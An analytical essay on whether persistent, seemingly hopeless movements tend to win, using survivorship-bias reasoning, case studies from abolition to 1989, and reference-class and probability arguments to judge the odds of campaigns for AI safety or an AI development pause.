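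In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the same 98 issues to see whether the original winners were still winning.

It is fair to object when someone counts a young movement as a failure, since it may still win. But that is a poor reason for hope, because people can say the same of every cause that has not won, including the ones that never will. It also doesn't help people who think they have a deadline. They need to know what share of movements won within the time available, which means counting a movement that won eighty years later as a failure.

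### Victories that came undone

A count of failures can also be too low if it ends before a successful movement loses what it won. A researcher who checked on the American temperance movement in 1925 would have called its constitutional amendment one of the greatest victories any persistent movement had ever won. The amendment also looked almost impossible to reverse, because three-quarters of the states must agree to change the Constitution, but it was repealed in 1933.

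Sometimes a movement's victory prompts the opposition that later reverses it. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes that this success led opponents of abortion to organize. They campaigned for 49 years, mostly without getting what they wanted, before the Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Anyone counting before then would have listed the abortion-rights movement as a success and the anti-abortion movement as a persistent failure.

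In 2015 students at the University of Missouri protested the university's handling of racism. The president and the campus chancellor resigned, and the board adopted new policies and promised more money. But the dispute had angered state legislators, who imposed financial penalties, and bad publicity put off applicants, especially Black ones. The university ended up with fewer Black students and less money to teach them. At Yale, students with similar complaints also won most of their main demands. The administration set up a building-renaming process that other students and alumni could accept, and the gains lasted.

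*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) describes Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's argument that governments expand welfare to quiet the poor during disorder and usually take the concessions back once it ends. Many researchers have tested this argument without reaching a clear answer. If it is right, a study that followed poor people's movements for only a short time would count many wins that were later reversed.

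Chenoweth and Stephan's rule has the same weakness because it requires only that a campaign achieve its aim within a year of its peak. Egyptian protesters forced President Hosni Mubarak out in February 2011, after eighteen days. In July 2013 the army removed his elected successor and took power again.

The victories in the two stock examples have lasted better than most. Slavery did not become legal again in the British Empire or the United States, though Southern states took away much of the freedom that Black Americans had gained after the Civil War. The Czech Republic is still a democracy. But whether the fall of communism illustrates a lasting victory depends on the country chosen. Belarus became independent in 1991 and elected Alexander Lukashenko president in 1994, and he was still in office thirty years later.

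## Whether persistence is what made the winners win

People who tell stories about abolition and 1989 usually mean that the campaigners won because they kept going. The success rate of persistent movements can't show whether that is true. If one in fifty wins, it may still have won because it persisted, and if half win, they might have won anyway.

### What a list of winners can show

A researcher who studies only winners can't find out how often movements win. But winners are the right cases to study when looking for a *necessary condition*, which an outcome requires but which doesn't guarantee it. Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, illustrated this with the claim that a social revolution can happen only when the state is in crisis. To test this, a researcher should take a random sample of revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each one. Adding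 countries that had a crisis but no revolution would be pointless, because the claim allows for them.

If persistence is necessary for lost causes to win, every winner must have persisted. But even if every winner did, that may be very weak evidence that persistence is necessary. In the table, 1,000 imaginary movements start with poor prospects.

| | Won | Lost | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
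| Persisted | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |
| Gave up | 0 | 49 | 0% |
| All movements | 20 | 980 | 2% |

No movement won without persisting, yet learning that a movement has persisted raises its chance only from 2% to 2.1%. When every winner persisted, the chance for a movement that persists is

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{persist})=\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{persist})}$$

Here 95.1% of the movements persisted, so dividing by that share changes almost nothing. The movements that persisted would have had a 4% chance of winning if only half of the 1,000 had persisted, and a 40% chance if only 50 had. The 20 winners would look the same in each case. Baumgartner and colleagues found that persistence is common, at least in Washington.

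The table also doesn't show that the 49 quitters lost because they quit. They may have quit because they could see they were losing. Even if they had carried on and done as well as the others, only about one of them would have won.

Dion also worked out how many winners a researcher needs to check. He compared two hypotheses. If the condition is necessary, every winner has it. If it is not, each winner has it with some probability *a*, simply because it is common. When the two hypotheses start out equally likely and *n* winners in a row turn out to have the condition, the probability that it is necessary is

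$$\frac{1}{1+a^n}$$

With *a* at 50%, one winner raises the probability from 50% to 67%, and five winners raise it to 97%. Dion offered this as a defence of studies with only a few cases. He also warned that the number rises steeply when most winners would have had the condition anyway, as his formula shows:

| Share of winners that would have persisted anyway | Winners in a row needed for 95% confidence |
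|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 95% | 58 |

If 95% of movements persist whether or not they win, the 20 winners in the first table raise the probability that persistence is necessary from 50% to only 74%. Two winners, such as abolition and Charter 77, raise it to 53%.

Even that overstates the evidence from the stock examples, because the formula assumes that nobody chose the winners for their persistence. As Dion explained, someone who thinks revolutions need charismatic leaders mustn't choose revolutions in a way that favours charismatic leaders. Speakers choose victories that took a long struggle, so they would find persistence in every case even if most lost causes that later won did so quickly.

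A condition can also be necessary but trivial. Dion's example is oxygen, which every presidential election requires. A vague condition can never fail the test, because someone can always stretch it to fit. The London committee against the slave trade stopped meeting for about seven years after 1797. We can still call its campaign persistent, but by that standard few movements ever give up.

Methodologists disagree about whether to look only at winners. Jason Seawright proposed a different test in 2002, and *Watching Your Posterior*, a reply to him, called it a fundamental critique of several earlier procedures, including Dion's. Looking at quitters is useful because a quitter that won would refute the claim that a cause must persist to win. The Chartists are close to such a case, because most of their demands became law after their movement had faded. Somebody may have to persist for a lost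 cause to win, but it need not be the people who started it.

Some campaigns also win before they have had to persist. In 1995 Shell planned to dump the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, many German drivers began to avoid Shell's petrol stations, and the company gave in within a few weeks. Giugni, who tells the story, adds that the activists seem to have expected this, or at least hoped for it, so it wasn't a lost cause. The revolutions of 1989 are a better counterexample.

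### Evidence from inside one victory

A single case can reveal things that counting cases misses. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney reviewed the stern warnings about selection bias given to political scientists who study a few cases. They also discussed Ronald Rogowski's objection that some influential studies broke the rules for choosing cases and still produced valuable findings.

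Collier, Brady and Seawright's *Sources of Leverage in Causal Inference* distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A *data-set observation* is one row in a table, such as a movement with its age, size and result. A *causal-process observation* is a fact about how something happened within one case. Henry Brady had used such facts to study the American presidential election of 2000, when television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida before polling stations had closed in the western part of the state. An economist estimated from voting statistics that the announcement had lost George W. Bush at least 10,000 votes there. Brady pointed out that only about ten minutes of voting remained, and that roughly 4,200 people would still have been due to vote. The estimate therefore had to be wrong, and Brady could show this without comparing Florida with a sample of other states.

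To show that persistence helped a movement win, a historian would look for evidence that at some decisive moment the campaigners used something only years of work could have given them, such as trust, experience or an organization. It should also be hard to see how events would have gone the same way without it.

In *Beyond Mill*, Seawright considers comparing whole cases a weak way to establish causes because it requires implausible assumptions, though he thinks it is still worth doing. Countries or movements differ in too many ways at once. Tracing events within one case avoids some of this problem, but it can't show how likely persistence is to succeed. It also tempts people who know the ending to see every earlier step as leading there, which was Butterfield's complaint about histories that begin with Luther.

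### Organization or national crisis?

William Gamson studied 53 American challenging groups and found that how they organized and behaved affected their success. Groups did better if they had a single demand rather than several, had a central leadership, avoided splits and gave members some personal benefit for taking part. If he is right, campaigners can do a good deal to bring about their own success.

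Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Giugni's review, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, Goldstone found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded. He then used a statistical model that treats the date of each success as partly a matter of chance, and found that organization and tactics didn't affect the timing either. He thought broad national crises were crucial, because a depression or a war puts the government under pressure, and groups that have been getting nowhere suddenly win concessions.

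Gamson replied the same year, as did John Foley and Homer Steedly, who had found in an earlier reanalysis that successful groups tended to be united and to have allies. Most of the argument was about methods. In 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross concluded that what the protesters controlled, above all their beliefs and goals, mattered more than outside support or the wider situation. In 1992 a third team ran the analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with the team's own changes. They found that groups did better if they avoided splits and didn't try to replace their opponents, but they accepted some of Goldstone's points and asked for a model that included both strategy and circumstances.

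The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggested, because Gamson had also found that political crises seemed to affect the results. The 53 groups are also too few to settle the matter. Many of them were trade unions, and one union's victory could make the next one easier, so the sample contains fewer than 53 independent cases. Goldstone's point about crises is easier to accept than his conclusion that organization has no effect, which is probably too strong, since most of the later analyses found some effect.

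This dispute was about organization and tactics, and a group can persist for decades with poor organization and bad tactics. If Goldstone is right, persistence may still help, because a group that lasts thirty years will live through more national crises than one that lasts three.

### Why 1989 and not 1956

On 4 June 1989 Poland held its first partly free election under communist rule. The trade union Solidarity went on to win every seat open to it in the lower house and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. On the same day Chinese soldiers finished clearing Tiananmen Square in Beijing, after killing hundreds, possibly thousands, of people in the surrounding streets. The Chinese protesters had been as brave as the Poles, and at times about a million of them had been on the streets.

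This comparison is weak evidence for persistence, even though Solidarity was nearly nine years old and the Chinese protests had begun only seven weeks earlier. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Prague Spring of 1968 were also brief, but both were ended by force. By 1 November 1956 the Hungarians had a new government, which promised free elections and announced that it was leaving the Soviet Union's military alliance. Three days later Soviet tanks attacked Budapest. In 1968 Soviet and allied tanks ended the Czechoslovak reforms. Ten more years of campaigning beforehand would probably not have stopped the tanks in either country.

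By 1989 Soviet policy had changed. Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. When the allied governments got into trouble the next year, he didn't use the rest of his army to save them.

Giugni thinks the democracy movements clearly helped bring down the governments. But he argues that without Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the communist alliance, the protests would hardly have had such dramatic consequences, and might never have grown so large. In Leipzig, East Germany, 150 to 200 people joined a protest on 15 January 1989. From 16 October until Christmas, 110,000 to 450,000 marched there every Monday. Nine months of persistence by the January protesters can't account for such an increase. Kuran's model explains how a crowd can grow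 so quickly once people think it is safe to join, and Soviet policy gave them a reason to think so.

Gorbachev's policy made a large crowd in Leipzig possible, but it doesn't explain everything that happened there. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched past thousands of armed police and militiamen. The East German parliament had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing, and the government didn't need Soviet help to shoot civilians. Its local officials held back, partly because the crowd was so large.

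Years of organized persistence do not explain why the communist governments fell, because the persistence of the opposition did not predict which ones fell.

| Country | Organized opposition before 1989 | What happened in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Solidarity, with nearly ten million members in 1981, then mostly underground | A non-communist prime minister took office in August |
| Hungary | Small dissident circles, with new parties forming from 1987 | Reformers in the ruling party agreed to free elections in September |
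| East Germany | Small peace and environmental groups, mostly in churches | The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November |
| Bulgaria | A few small groups, mostly new | Party colleagues removed the leader on 10 November |
| Czechoslovakia | Charter 77, with about 1,900 signatories over twelve years | The communist leadership resigned on 24 November |
| Romania | Scattered individuals | The dictator fled on 22 December, about a week after the first protests |

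Romanians had been even less able to organize than Czechs, and their government fell faster. So once Soviet protection had gone, a country didn't need its own persistent movement to get rid of a communist government in 1989. The table doesn't rule out a role for persistence across the whole region, because people in each country followed events in the others. Romanians may have benefited from Polish persistence without having persisted much themselves.

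Some scholars think mass protest is overrated as a cause of revolutions. An essay published by History News Network distinguishes revolutions that begin when crowds reach a tipping point from those that begin when a state breaks down. It argues that without a breakdown, a tipping-point revolution achieves moderate success at best, and often ends in civil war or leaves the regime in place. The author reports using state-breakdown theory to predict the fall of Soviet communism. That deserves some credit, but one correct prediction is also a success story, and we'd need to know how many revolutions the theory predicted that never happened. Walder and Lu (2017) recall that the Soviet collapse led scholars to question the prevailing theories of revolution, which seemed unable to predict it or adequately explain it afterwards.

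Persistence mattered more to what came next. On 17 November 1989 police beat student marchers in Prague. Two days later Havel and other dissidents, many of them signatories of Charter 77, founded Civic Forum to speak for the protesters. They already knew and trusted one another, and the public knew that they had gone to prison for their opinions. Within a week they were negotiating with the government, and by the end of the year Havel was president. People who had just met probably could not have done this.

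Romania had no comparable group. Ion Iliescu, formerly a senior communist official, took charge of a new National Salvation Front and won the presidency the following May with about 85% of the vote. In Bulgaria the renamed Communist Party won the first free election. East Germany had dissidents, but they won less than 3% of the vote in March 1990, because most voters preferred parties with powerful backers in West Germany. Long persistence didn't guarantee dissidents a place in government, but it seems to have helped the Poles and the Czechs take over when the old rulers lost their nerve.

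### Would slavery have ended anyway?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change was the main cause of abolition. In his account, profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution. The sugar colonies of the British West Indies declined after the American Revolution, and Britain's new industrialists had little reason to protect them. Williams gave the abolitionists some credit, but he thought earlier historians had greatly exaggerated their importance.

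Seymour Drescher attacked the economic part of this argument in *Econocide* (1977). He showed that the West Indies had a larger share of British trade in the years before 1807 than before the American Revolution. Britain had also just captured colonies with plenty of unused land where planters could have forced enslaved Africans to grow sugar. The title refers to his conclusion that Britain damaged a thriving part of its own economy by abolishing the slave trade. He gave much of the credit for abolition to a mass movement whose supporters sent Parliament hundreds of petitions.

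Most historians now think Drescher was right to reject the claim of a long economic decline before 1807, though part of Williams's case still has support. David Beck Ryden, for example, argued in 2009 that planters had produced too much sugar and were in financial trouble by the time Parliament voted. That trouble may have made them easier to defeat, even if their industry wasn't doomed.

If Drescher is right, a campaign can defeat a profitable industry, but that doesn't mean this one was bound to win or even to happen. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argued that the American Revolution led Britons to organize against the slave trade in the 1780s, after many had disliked it for decades without doing anything. During the dispute with Britain, colonists complained that Parliament was enslaving them, and their British critics replied that slaveholders were in no position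 to talk about liberty. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the country and its empire still deserved respect.

Brown thinks that organized abolitionism might not have emerged when it did if the colonies had stayed in the empire. Planters in Virginia and South Carolina would have joined those in the West Indies in defending slavery, and ministers anxious to keep America would have avoided the subject. The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which people would probably have adopted sooner or later, or like neckties, which could easily never have caught on. He leans towards the second view, and thinks a modern industrial world with legal slavery was a real possibility.

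MacAskill uses the contingency of abolition to argue that people can change the moral direction of history. But if abolition was that contingent, its success is also less encouraging about a movement's odds of winning. The table uses invented numbers to compare 100 runs of history with an abolitionist movement and 100 without one.

| What ended the slave trade | Wins with a movement | Wins without one | Wins the movement added |
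|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly economic decline | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Mostly a strong movement | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| A movement with lucky timing | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Someone who cites abolition to encourage other campaigners usually wants to show that persistence both matters and tends to work. Only the middle row supports both claims. On Williams's view, the campaigners would probably have won, but mostly because their opponents were already in decline. On Brown's and MacAskill's view, the campaigners made an enormous difference in our history, but equally determined people in most other histories might have failed. Nobody can work out which row is right by counting outcomes across histories, because we have only one.

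The British case offers good evidence that luck and persistence worked together. The House of Commons defeated abolition bills repeatedly in the 1790s, once by only four votes. By 1806 Britain was at war with Napoleon and had a new, more sympathetic government. James Stephen, a lawyer who had spent years studying the trade, suggested banning British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented the ban as a way to hurt Britain's enemies, the leading abolitionists kept fairly quiet about it, and it passed. The ban ended a large part of the trade and made the rest harder to defend. A year later the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the trade entirely. The abolitionists hadn't caused the war or chosen the government, but someone new to the subject probably wouldn't have thought of Stephen's plan.

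The American victory depended even more on events that abolitionists didn't control. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whose work Dion discusses, wondered why economic arguments against slavery became more popular between 1843 and 1857, when the economy as a whole was prospering. He found a hidden depression among Northern workers, who may have been the decisive voters in the political realignment of the 1850s. Even so, in March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states that had it. The states never ratified it, because slaveholders had already begun to leave the Union. The war that followed did more than anything else to destroy slavery, though enslaved people who escaped to the Union army and abolitionists who pressed Lincoln helped turn it from a war for the Union into one against slavery.

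### Keeping a cause ready

In all these cases, campaigners seem to have needed an opening they couldn't create by themselves, such as a war, a depression or a change of policy in Moscow. But some were much better prepared than others to use it. This gives people a reason to persist, though how good a reason depends on how often openings come.

Suppose an opening has the same chance *h* of arriving each year. The chance of at least one within *t* years is

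$$1-(1-h)^t$$

Suppose also that the first opening decides the outcome. When it comes, a movement that has kept itself ready wins 30% of the time, while people who start from nothing win 5% of the time. Over twenty years, the chances are as follows.

| Chance of an opening each year | Chance of an opening within twenty years | Chance of winning if ready | Chance of winning if not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
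| 5% | 64% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 18% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Being ready makes victory six times as likely in every row, but this adds 16 percentage points to the chance of winning in the top row, which could justify a great deal of sacrifice, and half a point in the bottom row. Campaigners can't tell from their persistence alone which row they are in. After ten years without an opening, they should find the bottom row somewhat more plausible than they did at the start.

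If success depends on readiness, working at full strength every year may be a waste. The sociologist Verta Taylor (1989) studied how the American women's movement survived what she called *abeyance*, the period from 1945 to the 1960s when it had few members and little public support. The National Woman's Party, a small group of mostly elderly and well-off women, kept lobbying for equal rights and stayed in touch with sympathetic politicians. When Congress debated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the party pressed for the ban on job discrimination to cover sex as well as race, and the final law did. That opportunity came from the civil rights movement, which the party hadn't created. The party also had serious faults, including racism among its members, and its survival depended on people who could afford to spend decades on a cause without pay.

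Movements in abeyance can also miss a chance to win. Kuran's two countries look identical from the outside until someone protests, so the only way to find such a chance may be to try something that has failed before. An occasional protest or bill can therefore be worth the effort as a test, even if it will probably fail. But campaigners who exhaust their supporters on each attempt may have nobody left when one succeeds.

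## Whether any historical rate carries over to AI safety work

How long a cause should stay ready for an opening depends on how often openings come. People usually estimate that from earlier causes, so they first have to decide which ones are comparable. A campaign for an international halt to AI development is a moral campaign, but it is also an attempt to restrain a profitable industry and a request for something like an arms-control treaty. Each description puts the campaign in a different *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate its odds, and success rates may differ greatly between these classes.

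The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups. Statistics on English people with tuberculosis would match him more closely, but he also has an age, a job and a family history. Each extra fact makes the group smaller, until it contains only Smith, whose outcome isn't known yet. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. A life insurer with millions of records can do that, but nobody has reliable statistics on any narrow group that includes AI safety.

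Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that defining probability differently doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about Smith to base the belief on. Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always relative to a description. Smith has one chance of thriving given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no chance independent of any description. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell Smith which probability to use when deciding whether to make the trip.

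### Moral campaigns

Speakers who cite abolition treat AI safety as a moral campaign. Researchers have counted how often campaigns succeed, but not how often campaigns that looked hopeless succeed.

Abolitionists asked people to give up money for the sake of strangers, but the harm they opposed was already happening. Campaigners against advanced AI rely on a forecast, and if it is correct, everyone is in danger, including the owners of AI companies. A planter who fully understood the abolitionists still had a financial reason to oppose them, whereas an AI executive who became convinced that his product would kill his children would have a strong reason to stop. Comparing the AI campaign to abolition may therefore make it look harder or easier than it is, depending on how difficult it is to convince people of the danger.

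A partial victory is also worth less in AI safety than it was in the campaign against slavery. Britain's act of 1833 freed people in British colonies even though slavery continued in Brazil and the United States. If one country stops building dangerous AI and another carries on, people in both countries may die.

### Campaigns to restrain a profitable technology

A closer comparison is with technologies that people did not pursue because of concerns about harm to others, even though they could have expected to gain a lot. The research group AI Impacts looks for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, and finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the three cases the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up.

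| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards expect blame for harm but little credit for speed |

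These decisions, wise or not, show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this mainly to social norms, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator might not have survived the scandal. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as more were built, but around 1970 regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

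AI Impacts itself says the biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Society might gain trillions from a cooler planet, but no company could have charged for it, whereas AI companies can charge for what they make. The essay also compared the sums at stake in its cases with funding for AI, which was then around $100 billion a year. That comparison is out of date. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI.

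In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies, treats them as long pauses that existing institutions achieved. He thinks it is much easier to regulate against inventing something than to stop it spreading once others can copy it. A commenter on the piece objected that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, so politicians will find AI harder to give up than nuclear power.

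Timing matters too. Opponents of geoengineering discouraged research when hardly anyone had built a career on it, and even then the taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has a huge workforce. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine than to spot an illegal nuclear plant.

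Another researcher, who had joined protests against AI, made a similar collection of cases focused on protest. It covers technologies with powerful backers, including nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and genetically modified crops, and leaves out cases where protest played little part. In 1989 protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 planned nuclear tests. European campaigners helped halt new approvals of modified crops by 1999, even though the companies opposing them spent heavily on lobbying and advertising.

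The researcher spent only a few hours on each case and guessed how much difference the protests had made. The guesses are 30 to 50 percentage points for the European halt on modified crops, 5 to 15 for the nuclear arms treaties of 1987 and 1991, and 1 to 10 for the tightening of international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1990. These figures are rough, but they are lower for the international agreements, which are the cases most relevant to campaigners for a global pause.

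Neither collection can give a success rate, because neither researcher set out to find failures. AI Impacts excludes them by definition, since a technology that people tried and failed to resist isn't a resisted temptation. Failures aren't hard to find. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided to go ahead three months later, and the United States tested one in 1952. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against a new type of nuclear reactor at Creys-Malville in France. Police killed one of them, and the reactor opened anyway. Despite opposition to genetically modified crops, American farmers now plant them on more than 90% of their maize and soybean fields.

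The campaign against genetically modified crops counts as a victory in Europe and a defeat in the United States. AI Impacts qualifies several of its uninvestigated examples, such as fracking and various weapons, with "in some countries". Success in one country is enough for someone there who only wants to keep fracking away from home. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, campaigners have to succeed in every country where someone could build one. Suppose there are six such countries, and a campaign has an 80% chance of success in each. If the results are independent, the chance of success in all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Countries might instead agree to stop only if the others do, in which case either all of them would stop or none would.

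### Technical research against a deadline

Trying to make AI systems safe is more like trying to land on the Moon or develop COVID-19 vaccines. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Scientists produced COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, within a year of identifying the virus.

These examples have the same defect as abolition. When the United States expanded its cancer research in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but decades of trials have not produced one effective enough to license. Those researchers were as determined as the engineers at NASA. Nobody has a full list of urgent research programmes, so their success rate is unknown too.

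Engineers could also see whether a rocket had reached the Moon. AI researchers may not be able to tell whether a system more capable than they are is safe or only behaves well during tests. On the other hand, they don't need to win a vote, and no industry profits from their failure the way planters profited from slavery.

It would be a mistake to average the rates of the three classes, even if someone knew them, because the odds depend on how the different efforts fit together. Suppose that political restraint and technical research each have an independent 10% chance of success. If either is enough to prevent catastrophe, the chance is

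$$1-0.9\times0.9=19\%$$

If both are necessary, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. People who think a pause is useful only for giving researchers time to solve the technical problem are closer to this second case, while those who think the technical problem may be easy are closer to the first. We can't tell from a historical rate which of them is right.

### Old causes could lose for decades

The campaigns that people cite had no fixed deadline. Supporters of votes for American women issued a declaration at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. The movement then had 72 years to fail and try again before the Constitution guaranteed women the vote in 1920. By then, only one of the declaration's signers was known to be alive.

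The next table applies the earlier calculation to victories instead of openings. It shows how much such time raises the overall chance of winning if the yearly chance is constant.

| Time available | 1% chance each year | 2% chance each year | 5% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 years | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 years | 39% | 64% | 92% |

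A cause with a 2% chance of winning each year has about a 64% chance of winning within fifty years, but only about a 10% chance within five. To have a 64% chance within five years, it would need about an 18% chance each year. An AI campaigner with only five years could therefore be as good as the abolitionists, face an equally strong opponent, and still be far more likely to fail.

Nobody knows how long there is before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or whether it will. Let *h* be the chance that the cause wins in a given year, and *d* the chance that, if it hasn't won, an irreversible disaster happens that year. The chance that victory comes first is

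$$\frac{h}{h+d(1-h)}$$

If *h* is 2% and *d* is zero, the cause eventually wins, even if it takes generations. If *d* is also 2%, its chance of ever winning falls to about 51%, and if *d* is 10%, it falls to 17%. The British abolitionists lost vote after vote in the 1790s but could bring another bill each time, whereas people who expect AI to cause extinction think a single loss would be final.

A pause may also have to last. If it has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving fifty years is only 36%.

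The deadline does make small victories more valuable. A five-year delay would raise the chance in the 2% column from 10% to 18%, even if the delay achieved nothing else. The yearly chance may also rise, since accidents and more capable systems could make the danger easier to believe in. Delaying dangerous AI for a year gives researchers and negotiators another year to work, whereas delaying a slave ship for a year did not make slavery easier to end.

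### Why history holds no record of human extinction

If humanity had failed to prevent its own extinction, nobody would be here to discuss the failure. Any species that can study its own history will therefore find that it has survived, so humanity's survival of every danger so far is less reassuring than people sometimes think.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes some dangers look rarer than they are. In their simplest example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Among 1,000 such planets, about 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants, and about 50 of the other 500 have survivors. An eruption therefore appears in the history of only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, although the true rate is 50%. The error grows as eruptions get deadlier, and Ćirković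 and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly end humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He accepts that inhabitants of a dangerous planet will find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would predict. But people don't know which kind of planet they live on, and their survival is evidence that it isn't a dangerous one. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so that over a long history the observed rate is a good guide to the true one.

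They cancel in an example with 1,000 violent planets, which each have a 50% chance of an eruption in each of ten ages, and 1,000 calm planets, which each have a 10% chance. Each eruption again leaves survivors 10% of the time.

| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still inhabited after ten ages | 2 or 3 | 389 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 1 | 39 |

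Suppose an inhabitant finds traces of one eruption in ten ages and concludes that the rate is about 10% per age. On a violent planet this would be badly wrong. But 39 out of the 40 planets with that history are calm, so the conclusion is nearly always right. The deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference to this comparison. The 10% chance of surviving the one eruption appears on both sides and drops out:

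$$\frac{0.1\times0.9^9\times0.1}{0.5\times0.5^9\times0.1}\approx 40$$

The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related objection. It imagines a planet whose sky is blue only if there have been catastrophes. Once people there know how many catastrophes there have been, they learn nothing more about the danger from the color of the sky.

Thomas also explains why survivorship bias is a misleading comparison. Ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet are good evidence for the diet if a researcher picked them at random when they were young, but not if he went looking for centenarians. Humanity's position isn't exactly like either case, so one has to work through the probabilities rather than rely on the analogy. Part of his argument depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute, and he expects some of them to object. But it is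 hard to avoid his main point that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even though they could not have had the opposite evidence.

If he is right, people can take some comfort from the past, at least about old dangers. Thomas discusses a calculation in which humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is about a million times as likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is one in 100 million as it is if the risk is seven in 100,000.

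None of this comfort extends to AI, for a simpler reason than the anthropic shadow. Humanity has lived with volcanoes for its whole history but never with machines more capable than itself, so there is no rate to observe. Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case. Even if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one until now. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is encouraging, but it can't show that campaigners against it had found a reliable method.

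### Fears that proved wrong

People who think AI is safe make the same mistake with history as people who think that hopeless causes win. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear that our technology will destroy us back to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. In a public debate the same year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed printing, and that people had thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

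These fears all come from a list of fears that look foolish now. Someone else could list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and asbestos, or warnings that came true, such as those about airships. Like the speaker's five victories, either list would be easy to compile whatever the true rate.

False alarms are also hard to count because a warning may later look unnecessary if people acted on it and prevented the harm. Trains, for example, became safer partly because frightened people demanded better brakes and signals.

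In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a favourite among people who worry about AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells it to people who are sure that superhuman AI is impossible. Experts were right that perpetual motion was impossible, so the story shows only that such judgments can be wrong, not how often they are.

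A campaigner who dismisses LeCun's example of trains because he picked it for being harmless can't then use abolition, picked for having won, to show that an AI pause is likely. The flaw in LeCun's argument also doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Whether it is depends on what AI systems do, how well people can control them, and what companies and governments decide, all of which people can investigate directly.

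### What happened in 2026

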